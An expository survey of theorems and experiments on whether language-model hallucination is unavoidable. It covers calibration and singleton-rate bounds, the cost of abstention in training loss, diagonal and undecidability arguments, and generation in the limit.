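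In another test, a model had to answer 8,192 questions whose answers all followed from 820 basic facts, as a person's age and zodiac sign follow from a date of birth. It got 9.1 per cent wrong, compared with 44.7 per cent when every answer was independent. Learning the structure takes up space in the parameters, but here it also saved space because the model could work out ten answers from one stored fact. This counts against the view that generalisation only competes with facts for memory.

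Wang and colleagues' models had to produce a digit, and any other output counted as wrong, so the probes don't show whether a model would have abstained if it could. Their theory does allow abstention. With 160 bits, a model could answer the 48 questions it has stored, decline the other 4,952 and make no errors, at a coverage of about 1 per cent. But the calculation leaves out the memory needed to record which questions those are. Storing that list exactly would take about 387 bits, more than twice the memory used for the answers.

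## Must a calibrated model hallucinate? (from 2023)

Extra memory can't help a model with a fact that its training text leaves out, such as Colin Merivale's birthday. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a theorem that predicts how often a base model will invent such facts. The prediction depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data.

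### Counting the facts that appear once

Suppose a small collection of text mentions Albert Einstein's birthday four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three other people once each. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next birthday will belong to someone not yet mentioned. The estimate is the share of mentions that are of birthdays appearing only once, which here is three in ten.

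To see why, set one mention aside and treat the other nine as the whole collection. The mention you set aside is new to that collection only if it was one of the three unique ones, so over all ten choices this happens three times in ten. More generally, suppose that each mention is an independent draw and concerns person $i$ with probability $p_i$. After $N$ mentions,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{share of unique mentions}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{unseen probability}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}.$$

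The two differ by at most $1/N$. Statisticians call the unseen probability the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues quote a bound showing that a million mentions are enough to estimate the missing mass to within 0.6 percentage points with 99 per cent probability, whatever the $p_i$ are.

The number of unique facts matters because a collection with many of them probably comes from a world with many more facts that it doesn't include. This doesn't imply that models get the unique facts wrong, since a model may remember every one of them.

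### From unseen facts to false statements

In 2018, Kalai, Steve Hanneke, Gautam Kamath and Christos Tzamos published *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, about a learner that can ask a judge, such as a person, whether a piece of text is valid. According to Kalai and colleagues, the method needs only a reasonable amount of data but is not computationally efficient. The learner in the 2023 theorem has no judge and sees only text.

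Kalai and Vempala assume an idealised world in which each document makes at most one claim, all claims in the training text are true, and plausible false claims greatly outnumber true ones. One of their examples is a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody could work this out without reading the post, and changing the sandwich or the day gives a false post that looks just as likely. In the simplest version of the theorem, all claims missing from the training text look equally likely to be true.

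They also need a definition of calibration for a program that writes without a prompt. The model is calibrated if the claims it produces with any given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. Suppose it produces each of 1,000 claims with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so together they make up 10 per cent of its output. It is calibrated on them if they also make up 10 per cent of real text. But a single true claim could account for all of that 10 per cent, while the other 999 are false and never appear. The model would still be calibrated on these claims, even though the false ones make up 9.99 per cent of its output.

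The proof works in a similar way. Good–Turing estimation gives the share of real text that consists of claims missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to devote about the same share of its own output to unseen claims. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false, so nearly all of that share is false too. With at least 99 per cent probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

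where $n$ is the number of training documents and $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the share of them whose fact appears exactly once. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's unprompted output that is false. If half of all posts about lunches report a fact that appears once, a calibrated model invents about half of the lunches it writes about.

This argument does not apply to all facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for models to invent book and article titles, which were among the most notorious hallucinations of 2023, because most publications appear in several places, such as reading lists and their authors' websites. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The argument does not apply to arithmetic either, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Despite their paper's title, they warn readers not to conclude that hallucination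 is inevitable, since developers were already reducing it after pretraining.

They did not measure the singleton rate of any real training collection. They expect web text to contain many unremarkable facts that appear only once, for example in public meeting notes. They also point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. If this is true of facts in web text, collecting more text would not remove the problem.

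The theorem is weak for birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the term with 300 in it is 300/364, or 82 per cent. Unless more than 82 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appeared only once, the theorem does not guarantee that the model will make any errors.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues closed this gap in 2025 with a proof that also allows for prompts and answers of "I don't know". It compares two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. A program that writes only valid statements has in effect separated them from invalid ones, so a program that can't tell the two apart should make mistakes when it writes.

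Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The judging test takes half of its items from the distribution of training text, which contains no errors by assumption, and half at random from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a statement if it would write that statement with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and otherwise rejects it. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of items it misjudges (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid"), and $\mathrm{err}$ the share of errors in its own writing. Then

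$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of statements the model accepts, so $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model writes such statements and how often they occur in real text.

The proof has two cases, one for each way of misjudging an item. If the model accepts an error, this adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, because half of the test is divided equally among the errors. But the model accepts an item only if it writes that item with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the error adds more than twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$.

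The other way is to reject valid statements. If the rejected ones make up a share $b$ of real text, they add $b/2$ to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. Rejected statements must then make up the same share of the model's output, apart from the gap $\delta$. Very little of that output can be rejected valid statements, since there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and the model gives each of these a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest of the share consists of errors.

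Merivale's birthday shows how tight the lower bound can be. Without "I don't know" as an option, there is one valid date and 364 errors. A base model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, and so rejects them all. It is right about the errors but wrong about the valid date, which makes up half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = 1/2$, and $\delta = 0$. The formula gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

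### Why training closes the gap

The bound would mean little if $\delta$ were usually large, but pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every accepted statement by a factor $s$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. At $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, the cross-entropy loss changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A}),$$

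and the size of this is exactly $\delta$. If accepted statements make up 70 per cent of real text but only 60 per cent of the model's output, increasing $s$ slightly lowers the loss. Once training reaches a minimum, no such improvement is left and $\delta$ is zero, provided that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

This is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold and even a model that gives every string the same probability satisfies it. A developer could estimate $\delta$ by comparing how often real text and the model's output exceed the threshold. The weak requirement makes the theorem stronger, because a model that avoids errors about unlearnable facts must fail even this requirement.

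### A minimum error rate for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues imagine a list of questions, each with one correct answer chosen at random. In the training data a question may come with its answer or with "I don't know", and both replies are valid. The singleton rate is now the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If there are at least $|\mathcal{E}|$ wrong answers to every question, then with at least 99 per cent probability

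$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is only 0.5 per cent, but the third is large unless there are very many examples. With a million examples, the third term is 11.8 per cent, which leaves a minimum error of about 7.7 per cent minus $\delta$. With 100 million, it is 1.5 per cent, and the minimum error is 18 per cent minus $\delta$. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the bound is negative, so it does not imply that the model must make any errors.

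They also prove that an efficient training method can produce a calibrated model that does only slightly worse than this minimum. The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 20 per cent and $\delta = 0$.

| Training examples | Every calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

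The last column is for a model that memorises every answer in its training data, even those that appear only once. For a question it has never seen answered, it gives "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. It therefore makes errors only about people whose birthdays never appeared in the data. The percentages assume that users ask about the same mix of people as appears in the training text. They would be lower if users asked mainly about celebrities, and higher if they asked about people like Merivale.

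The comparison with judging also covers errors that better generalisation can fix. A trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two, doesn't use the word "She" when it finishes "She lost it and was completely out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" is right. On an equal mix of "she" and "he" sentences, it is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses more context doesn't make this mistake. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter in its reasoning and correctly counted one. Neither using more context nor reasoning letter by letter would help a model give a stranger's birthday.

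### What abstention costs in training loss

Kalai and colleagues limit their conclusion to base models because, under the inequality, a model can make few errors about facts it can't judge only if $\delta$ is large. The error-free question-answer table, for example, is badly miscalibrated.

But miscalibration alone doesn't reduce errors. A model that gave 29 August as every stranger's birthday would also have a large $\delta$ and still be wrong 364 times in 365. To reduce errors, the model has to move probability from dates to abstention.

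Moving it raises the loss. Kalai and colleagues don't put a figure on this, but a simple calculation does. Suppose half of the training replies to questions about unseen people give a date and the other half are "I don't know". A model that matches these proportions is calibrated, and nearly half of its replies to such questions are false. If it gives a date only 1 per cent of the time instead, the extra loss per question is

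$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(0.5)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(0.01)\big) = 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} = 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ stands for a choice between two outcomes, one of which has probability $q$. On these questions, the error rate drops from about 50 to about 1 per cent, and $\delta$ rises from 0 to 0.49.

An even split overstates how often people write that they don't know someone's birthday, which favours the abstaining model. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence to admit ignorance if its training text contains no such retractions. The last column below therefore assumes that 99 per cent of training replies give a date.

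| Share of replies that still give a date | Extra loss if 50% of training replies give one | Extra loss if 99% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 bits | 3.21 bits |
| 1% | 2.33 bits | 6.50 bits |
| 0.1% | 3.98 bits | 9.79 bits |

The loss becomes infinite if the model never gives a date, so ordinary pretraining can't produce complete abstention while some training replies give one. But the extra loss applies only to questions of this kind. If one came up every 10,000 tokens, an extra 6.5 bits would add 0.00065 bits per token to the average loss. For comparison, Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.4 for human text, or about 3.6 bits per token. On these assumptions, a model could give up almost all of its guesses about strangers' birthdays and still predict text nearly as well overall.

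### Keeping the change away from grammar

A small average loss could still do damage if it fell on the wrong words. The total cost of departing from the distribution of real text is a sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\hat{p}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

A model can therefore match real text everywhere except at the points where it would state an unknown fact. All of the extra loss then falls on those points, and the theorem does not require the model to write worse sentences.

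This is harder to arrange in a real network. After "Colin Merivale was born on", almost any fluent continuation is a date, so the model has to choose different words earlier and perhaps leave out the sentence. It also has to distinguish Merivale from Einstein, whose birthday it should give. The same parameters produce the grammar and the facts, so training that discourages dates in one place may affect other places too.

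Vempala is wary of making such a change during pretraining. He told IBM's online magazine, Think, that developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong next word. But researchers don't fully understand why ordinary log-loss produces models that can write entire documents, so he considered it unclear whether a different objective "might reduce overall performance".

Zhao and colleagues' results with small models are somewhat reassuring, because leaving database facts out of the training loss did not make the models noticeably worse at language. But a database value filled each factual slot, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model had to abstain there.

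Developers can avoid Vempala's worry by leaving pretraining as it is and changing the model's replies afterwards. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave early evidence that such changes affect calibration. Its two plots compare the model's confidence in the answers A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice test with how often those answers were right. Confidence and accuracy agreed closely before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and much less closely afterwards.

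Kalai and Vempala reprint the plots as consistent with their account that post-training reduces hallucinations and increases calibration error, but they caution that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure the kind of calibration their theorem concerns. The test also had no "I don't know" option, so the plots can't show whether the model abstained more after losing calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same loss of reliable calibration after further training. Their results are closer to the theorem because they group answers by meaning.

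### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 theorem on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing details such as actor, director and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The theorem allows hallucination to be this far below the singleton rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which also increased.

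They then deliberately added miscalibration by giving some training examples extra weight. With 5,000 film records, giving extra weight to 312 of them halved the hallucination rate in some cases. When they gave all the records extra weight, the rate returned to its original level because the proportions were unchanged.

The next experiments used larger networks and 10,000 invented biographies with details such as birth date and employer. For T5-Small, Miao and Kearns chose data with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent and, late in training, repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate dropped by about 40 per cent in biographies that the model wrote freely. Its accuracy on direct questions barely changed, while the accuracy of a model trained without the repetition kept improving.

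The theorem doesn't explain why the timing of repetition mattered so much. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the smaller reduction is probably a better estimate of what early repetition would do in them. That estimate would still need testing on large models and on facts other than invented biographies.

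These models did not learn to abstain. Miao and Kearns suggest that the repetition made them overconfident about certain facts, so they produced those facts more often and had fewer occasions to guess. They warn that such a model may keep producing the repeated facts, and that heavy repetition could make it worse at learning rules such as arithmetic. Their experiments support the claim that developers can trade calibration for fewer false statements, but doing so through repetition could reduce variety and perhaps generalisation, while well-placed abstention need not reduce either.

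### New statements that are true

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. Within the 2023 assumptions it can't. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and prove that an innovative model almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. Let $g(U)$ be the share of its output that consists of unseen statements, $|U|$ the number of unseen statements and $K$ the largest possible number of true ones. Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

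$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right).$$

If there are 1,000 unseen statements for every true one, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that 98 per cent or more of the model's new statements are false. A model that spreads probability over many unseen statements will produce mostly false ones. Concentrating probability on a few doesn't help, because the model has no way to pick the true ones. Within this framework, only a model that never produces an unseen statement avoids hallucination entirely.

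The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This rules out generalisation, even in arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't prove that a model must hallucinate in order to generalise. A model can also abstain, since a reply that makes no claim about the world can't be a false claim.

Das and Srivastava's experiments used small n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous few, trained on about 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new statements closely matched the share that human and machine judges rejected. But the judges assessed whether each text could be a review, which tests whether it makes sense, not whether it is true. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models. They add that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination while innovation continues. The 2018 method with a judge had a similar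 aim.

A more direct criticism of the assumptions comes from Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They point out that the 2023 framework leaves almost no probability for unseen statements that are true, although scientists look for exactly such statements. They therefore separate a "frontier" of candidates, which existing data make plausible without settling, from the much larger mass of arbitrary claims. If every candidate on the frontier has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, then

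$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected hallucinations on the frontier}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

Candidates that are 50 per cent likely to be true yield one discovery per hallucination. Those that are 90 per cent likely yield nine, and those that are 1 per cent likely yield one for every 99 hallucinations.

To test the theory, they trained two openly released models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test used materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. Both models found more of the new materials as that share rose. The same happened when the models had to propose changes to DNA sequences.

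For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also counted wrong answers on materials that came from the same version of the database as the training data but had not been used in training. Correct and incorrect new formulas increased together in this test, so a high singleton rate, which the 2023 theorem links to more hallucination, also went with better generalisation. The gain in discoveries persisted when the researchers held the number of distinct combinations of elements constant, so a wider range of elements in the training data doesn't explain it. The gain disappeared when they repeated the training data three or five times, which made the models less well calibrated.

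This is some of the best evidence that invention and useful generalisation can increase together. But the singletons here are combinations of elements, and a model can learn chemistry from a combination it has seen once, whereas it can't infer Merivale's birthday from another man's. The models also had to propose a formula every time. The scoring accepted only the recorded formula, so some of the "hallucinations" may have been workable materials.

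A model that can decline to answer could propose only its most likely candidates, which would give more discoveries per error but fewer in total. Researchers can also check a formula by calculation or in a laboratory before they rely on it. A wrong formula offered as a candidate for such a test isn't a hallucination, because the model has not presented it as fact.

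## Proofs that every model errs somewhere (from 2024)

Kalai and colleagues derive minimum error rates that depend on how often facts appear in the training text. In 2024, other researchers used computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, to argue more broadly that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its data, size or design. The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli.

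### A world with one right answer to everything

Nobody has a complete formal account of truth in the real world, so Xu and colleagues define a "formal world". It consists of every finite string of text $s$ and a function $f$ that gives each string its only correct completion, $f(s)$. The function is computable, meaning some program can calculate it. A language model is any program $h$ that returns an output for every input in finite time, and it hallucinates if $h(s) \neq f(s)$ for at least one $s$. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination in this sense is "no longer related to correctness or factualness in the real world".

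Developers in this world may train a model in any way and on any number of correct examples, provided that training eventually stops. The proof treats a model trained on no examples, one example, two examples and so on as separate models. It puts them all in one numbered list and numbers the inputs too. The table illustrates the argument with invented answers from three models.

| | 2 + 2 = ? | Capital of France? | Colin Merivale's birthday? |
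|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | Paris | 3 July |
| Model 1 | 5 | **Paris** | 15 June |
| Model 2 | 4 | Lyon | **I don't know** |
| Ground truth $f$ | 5 | Rome | 12 May |

The bottom row replaces each bold answer on the diagonal with a different one, so Model 0 disagrees with $f$ about the sum, Model 1 about the capital and Model 2 about the birthday. If the lists of models and inputs both continue forever, each model still disagrees with $f$ at its own place on the diagonal, so every model on the list hallucinates on at least one input.

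A stronger version makes $f(s_i)$ differ from the answer of every model from 0 to $i$. Model $k$ is then wrong about input $k$ and every later input, so it makes infinitely many errors.

No program can list every program that always returns an output, so the argument can't cover all possible models at once. For an arbitrary model, Xu and colleagues instead apply it to a list that contains only that model. They construct the ground truth to contradict that model, and would construct a different one for another model.

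### What the proof counts as an error

The reasoning is valid, but it shows little about the real world. In the table, the "correct" sum of 2 and 2 is 5, because a model answered 4. Every model gets some ground truth wrong, but if a ground truth is computable, the program that computes it gets everything right. The theorem therefore rules out a model that would be right in every possible world, but not one that is right in ours. Xu and colleagues argue that the formal world is part of the real one and that the result carries over, but it would do so only if the constructed answers were true answers to real questions.

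A few real questions work like the diagonal argument. Any person or model that has to answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" will be wrong either way. Both can avoid a false statement by declining to choose.

In the theorem, each input has only one correct completion, the output of $f$, so "I don't know" is an error unless $f$ gives that answer, and "It's Paris" is an error if $f$ gives "Paris". In their discussion, Xu and colleagues nevertheless treat "I don't know" as the only reliable answer to a problem that a model can't compute. If that reply were acceptable for every input, a program that always gave it would never hallucinate, and the theorem would be false.

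If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, and the inputs from shorter strings to longer ones, the guaranteed errors for most models begin only with inputs about as long as the model's own file. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, that means a prompt of about 14 gigabytes. This is because there are $2^L$ ways to set $L$ bits of parameters, so most models of that size come at around position $2^L$ or later, and there are also roughly $2^L$ inputs of up to $L$ bits. Putting the model at the top of the list makes the errors start immediately, but only because $f$ then contradicts whatever the model answers, true or not.

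The proof does not depend on neural networks, fluency or generalisation. It applies equally to a calculator, a spelling checker and the question-answer table that never states a falsehood. If you list people instead of models, the same construction gives a world in which everyone is wrong about something.

Xu and colleagues exempt models that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database, because these get information about $f$ that wasn't in their training examples. This seems inconsistent with how they treat several models working together, which they count as one large model and therefore as bound by the theorem. A model with a fixed database is also a single program, so the diagonal argument would produce a ground truth that it gets wrong.

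### Problems that take too long

A more practical part of the paper concerns speed. Current models produce each answer in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question, for example with its square. Some problems need more steps, such as listing every string of $m$ characters made from the letters a and b. There are $2^m$ of them, so the list eventually becomes too long for any such model to write out. Another example is deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target, which takes more than polynomial time if P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture, is true.

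Xu and colleagues tested the listing task on three models, with three attempts at each length. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters succeeded with strings of up to two characters, GPT-3.5 up to five and GPT-4 up to six. All three models failed as $m$ grew, which Xu and colleagues consider consistent with their theory.

But the models failed long before they reached the theory's limit. At seven characters the full list has 128 strings, or 896 characters, which is shorter than many answers these models write easily. A program of a few lines could print it. Some other weakness, perhaps in keeping track of which strings they had already written, must have caused the failures. A model that recognised the problem could also truthfully say that the list was too long.

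### Questions no program can settle

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, appeal to problems that no program can solve, however long it runs. The most famous is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this. If one could, a second program could use the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then do the opposite.

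Banerjee and colleagues combine such results with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. They conclude that every stage of a language model's work, from compiling the training data to retrieving facts and generating text, has a non-zero probability of causing a hallucination. If so, no improvement in design, data or fact-checking could reduce that probability to zero.

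Undecidability alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It implies that a program that always answers yes or no about halting must get some cases wrong, but not that the program will get a birthday wrong. A lookup table of correct birthdays makes no retrieval errors, even though the halting problem is undecidable. Undecidability also doesn't give the probability of any error.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, describe this argument as a reduction to the halting problem and hence essentially another diagonal argument. They also point out that an undecidable question can have an acceptable answer. If asked whether the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is true, a model can correctly reply that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it.

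### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They allow each input $s$ a set of acceptable outputs, $F_0(s)$, and prove that there is a single choice of these sets for which every language model fails on infinitely many inputs. This ground truth can't be computable, because a program that calculated acceptable answers would itself be a model without errors.

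They then ask how often a user would see an error. If users' questions $S$ follow a probability distribution $\mu$, the hallucination probability of a model $h$ is

$$\mathrm{HP}_\mu(h) = \Pr\big(h(S) \notin F_0(S)\big).$$

They prove that, with enough training data, a suitable training method can make this probability arbitrarily small, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. They call the requirement on answers strong, and say it would essentially be enough for the most common answer to each question to be acceptable. The theorem makes no assumptions about grammar or about which answers are right.

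Both theorems can be true because infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after question 20 makes infinitely many different errors, but users see an error only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues compare this with data compression, where engineers accept methods that fail on many very improbable files.

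The training method in their proof is a "rote memoriser", which stores every training question with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. Very long questions are rare, and there are finitely many short ones, so with enough data the memoriser has stored nearly every question users are likely to ask.

The amount of data is enormous. Let $t$ be the share of questions longer than $\bar{n}$ characters, and let $A = |\Sigma|^{\bar{n}+1}$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the size of the alphabet. If $t$ is less than half the permitted error, a sufficient number of examples is

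$$\bar{m} = \left\lceil \frac{A}{t}\,\ln\frac{A}{2t} \right\rceil.$$

If the alphabet has 26 letters and a space, and only 0.4 per cent of questions are longer than 50 characters, then by the formula a model needs about $4 \times 10^{77}$ examples to get its hallucination probability below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Suzuki and colleagues show that no other method could do much better in the worst case, where every question is an arbitrary fact and there are no patterns from which to generalise. They don't claim that real models need this much data, since real language has patterns.

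This answers the diagonal argument by showing that infinitely many errors need not matter in practice. It is less reassuring about the trade-off between truth and generalisation, because the memoriser doesn't generalise at all. The memoriser never states a falsehood, even with little data, because an empty string makes no claim. More data only increases the share of questions it answers.

The result doesn't remove the minimum error rates for rare facts either. Kalai and Vempala's theorem also assumes that the training data and the real world have the same distribution, and the errors it describes come from having a finite sample. Suzuki and colleagues nevertheless set it aside as a result about training data that differ from the real world. Unlimited data from a fixed distribution would eventually include Merivale's birthday, but developers have limited text and new people keep being born.

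### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, instead uses mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies how to set rules, such as those of an auction, so that people with private information have reason to reveal it honestly. Karpowicz treats parts of a neural network as bidders that each hold some knowledge and try to influence the answer. An accounting scheme charges or credits each part for its influence.

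An ideal system would have four properties:

- *Truthfulness*: no part gains by misrepresenting what it knows.
- *Conservation*: the charges and credits add up to zero, which Karpowicz interprets as a guard against information that comes from nowhere.
- *Participation*: no part with relevant knowledge loses by contributing. An earlier version of the paper called for the system to reveal relevant knowledge.
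- *Optimality*: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

The proof borrows a theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. If a system is truthful and always chooses the best outcome, the charge to each part must follow from its effect on the others, plus an amount that doesn't depend on its own report. With two parts, balancing the account means covering a total $\Omega(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ with one amount that depends only on $\theta_1$ and another that depends only on $\theta_2$. Here $\theta_i$ is 1 if part $i$ reveals what it knows and 0 if it doesn't. Such a split is possible only if

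$$\Omega(1,1) - \Omega(1,0) - \Omega(0,1) + \Omega(0,0) = 0.$$

In a simple case, $\Omega$ is the number of relevant facts in the best answer. The account can balance if each of the two parts holds a different fact, since the sum is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$, but not if they hold the same fact, since the sum is then $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. Karpowicz calls such shared knowledge "contested". With more than two parts, this happens only if all of them share a fact.

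However, a model can have an unbalanced account without making a false statement. If two parts of a network both hold the correct date for the French Revolution, they meet the condition in this simple case, and the model could still give the correct date. A second theorem has the same limitation. Suppose one part gives the outcome that occurred a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and the model averages them to 0.5. The average of their losses is 1.20, while the loss of the averaged forecast is 0.69. Karpowicz proves that such a gap appears whenever the parts assign different probabilities to the outcome that occurred, and accepts that it measures disagreement, not hallucination.

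In the early version, Karpowicz claimed that no language model could have all four properties on any non-trivial question. In a later revision, he limits the theorem to contested knowledge and writes that it "asserts nothing unconditional about every LLM or every query". He adds that the proof never uses the participation property, and that the account can balance if honesty has to be advantageous only on average. It can also balance if a single answer can express all the relevant truth the system can derive. A model that writes free text can often produce such an answer.

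### The unfinished trade talks

Karpowicz illustrates the conflict with a question about the outcome of negotiations between Countries A and B in February 2025. The model has learned that the negotiations took place and that Country A wanted a trade agreement, but not how the negotiations ended. The table lists four possible answers and the drawback Karpowicz finds in each.

| Answer | Drawback |
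|---|---|
| It has no information about the outcome | Leaves out what the model knows |
| The countries agreed to cut tariffs by 15 per cent | Invents the result |
| They were negotiating a trade agreement, but the outcome is unknown to the model | May seem unsatisfying |
| It is not certain about anything to do with the talks | Disclaims facts that the model knows |

The partial answer is true, uses all the model's knowledge and contains nothing invented. Its only drawback is that a user may like it less than a confident invention, and user satisfaction isn't one of the four properties. It also appears to express all the relevant truth the model can derive, in which case the later version of the theorem doesn't apply. The example is therefore more useful as an illustration of how to avoid hallucination than as evidence that hallucination is unavoidable.

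How useful the partial answer is depends on what the user needs. Someone who has to know the result would still need a search or a later news report, but would at least know from the partial answer what to look up. The invented tariff cut doesn't supply the result either, and an importer who set prices by it would be worse off than one who knew the outcome was uncertain.

### Which sense of "inherent" survives

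The diagonal proofs show that hallucination is "inherent" in only one of the four meanings, that every model errs on some input, and only if refusing to answer can count as an error. Undecidability adds problems that no program can fully solve, but a model can decline to answer those too. Karpowicz's theorem doesn't show that every model errs, because its conclusion is about an accounting scheme, not the truth of what a model writes.

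The proofs do not settle whether the statistics of training, limited capacity or the way people grade answers make hallucination inherent in the other three senses. They also have no bearing on whether a model must make false statements in order to generalise, since the diagonal argument applies equally to a lookup table and a chatbot. Theorems about generation in the limit, which concern whether a learner can keep producing new and valid text, address that question more directly.

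## Truth against breadth (from 2024)

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) prove that a learner can eventually stop making errors even though, unlike a lookup table, it must keep producing new text. But the learner may produce only an ever smaller part of the valid text. Later researchers studied whether this loss of breadth is necessary.

### A game with an unknown language

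In this theory, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or, in discussions of hallucination, all true statements. The learner has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, $K$, and lists its strings one by one in any order, as long as every string in $K$ eventually appears. Each time the adversary lists a string, the learner outputs one of its own.

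Let $S_t$ be the set of strings listed by step $t$, and $a_t$ the learner's output. The learner generates in the limit if there is a step $t^*$ such that

$$a_t \in K \setminus S_t \quad \text{for every } t \ge t^*.$$

From step $t^*$ on, every output is valid and none repeats a listed string. The learner gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid, and in general it can't determine whether it has reached $t^*$.

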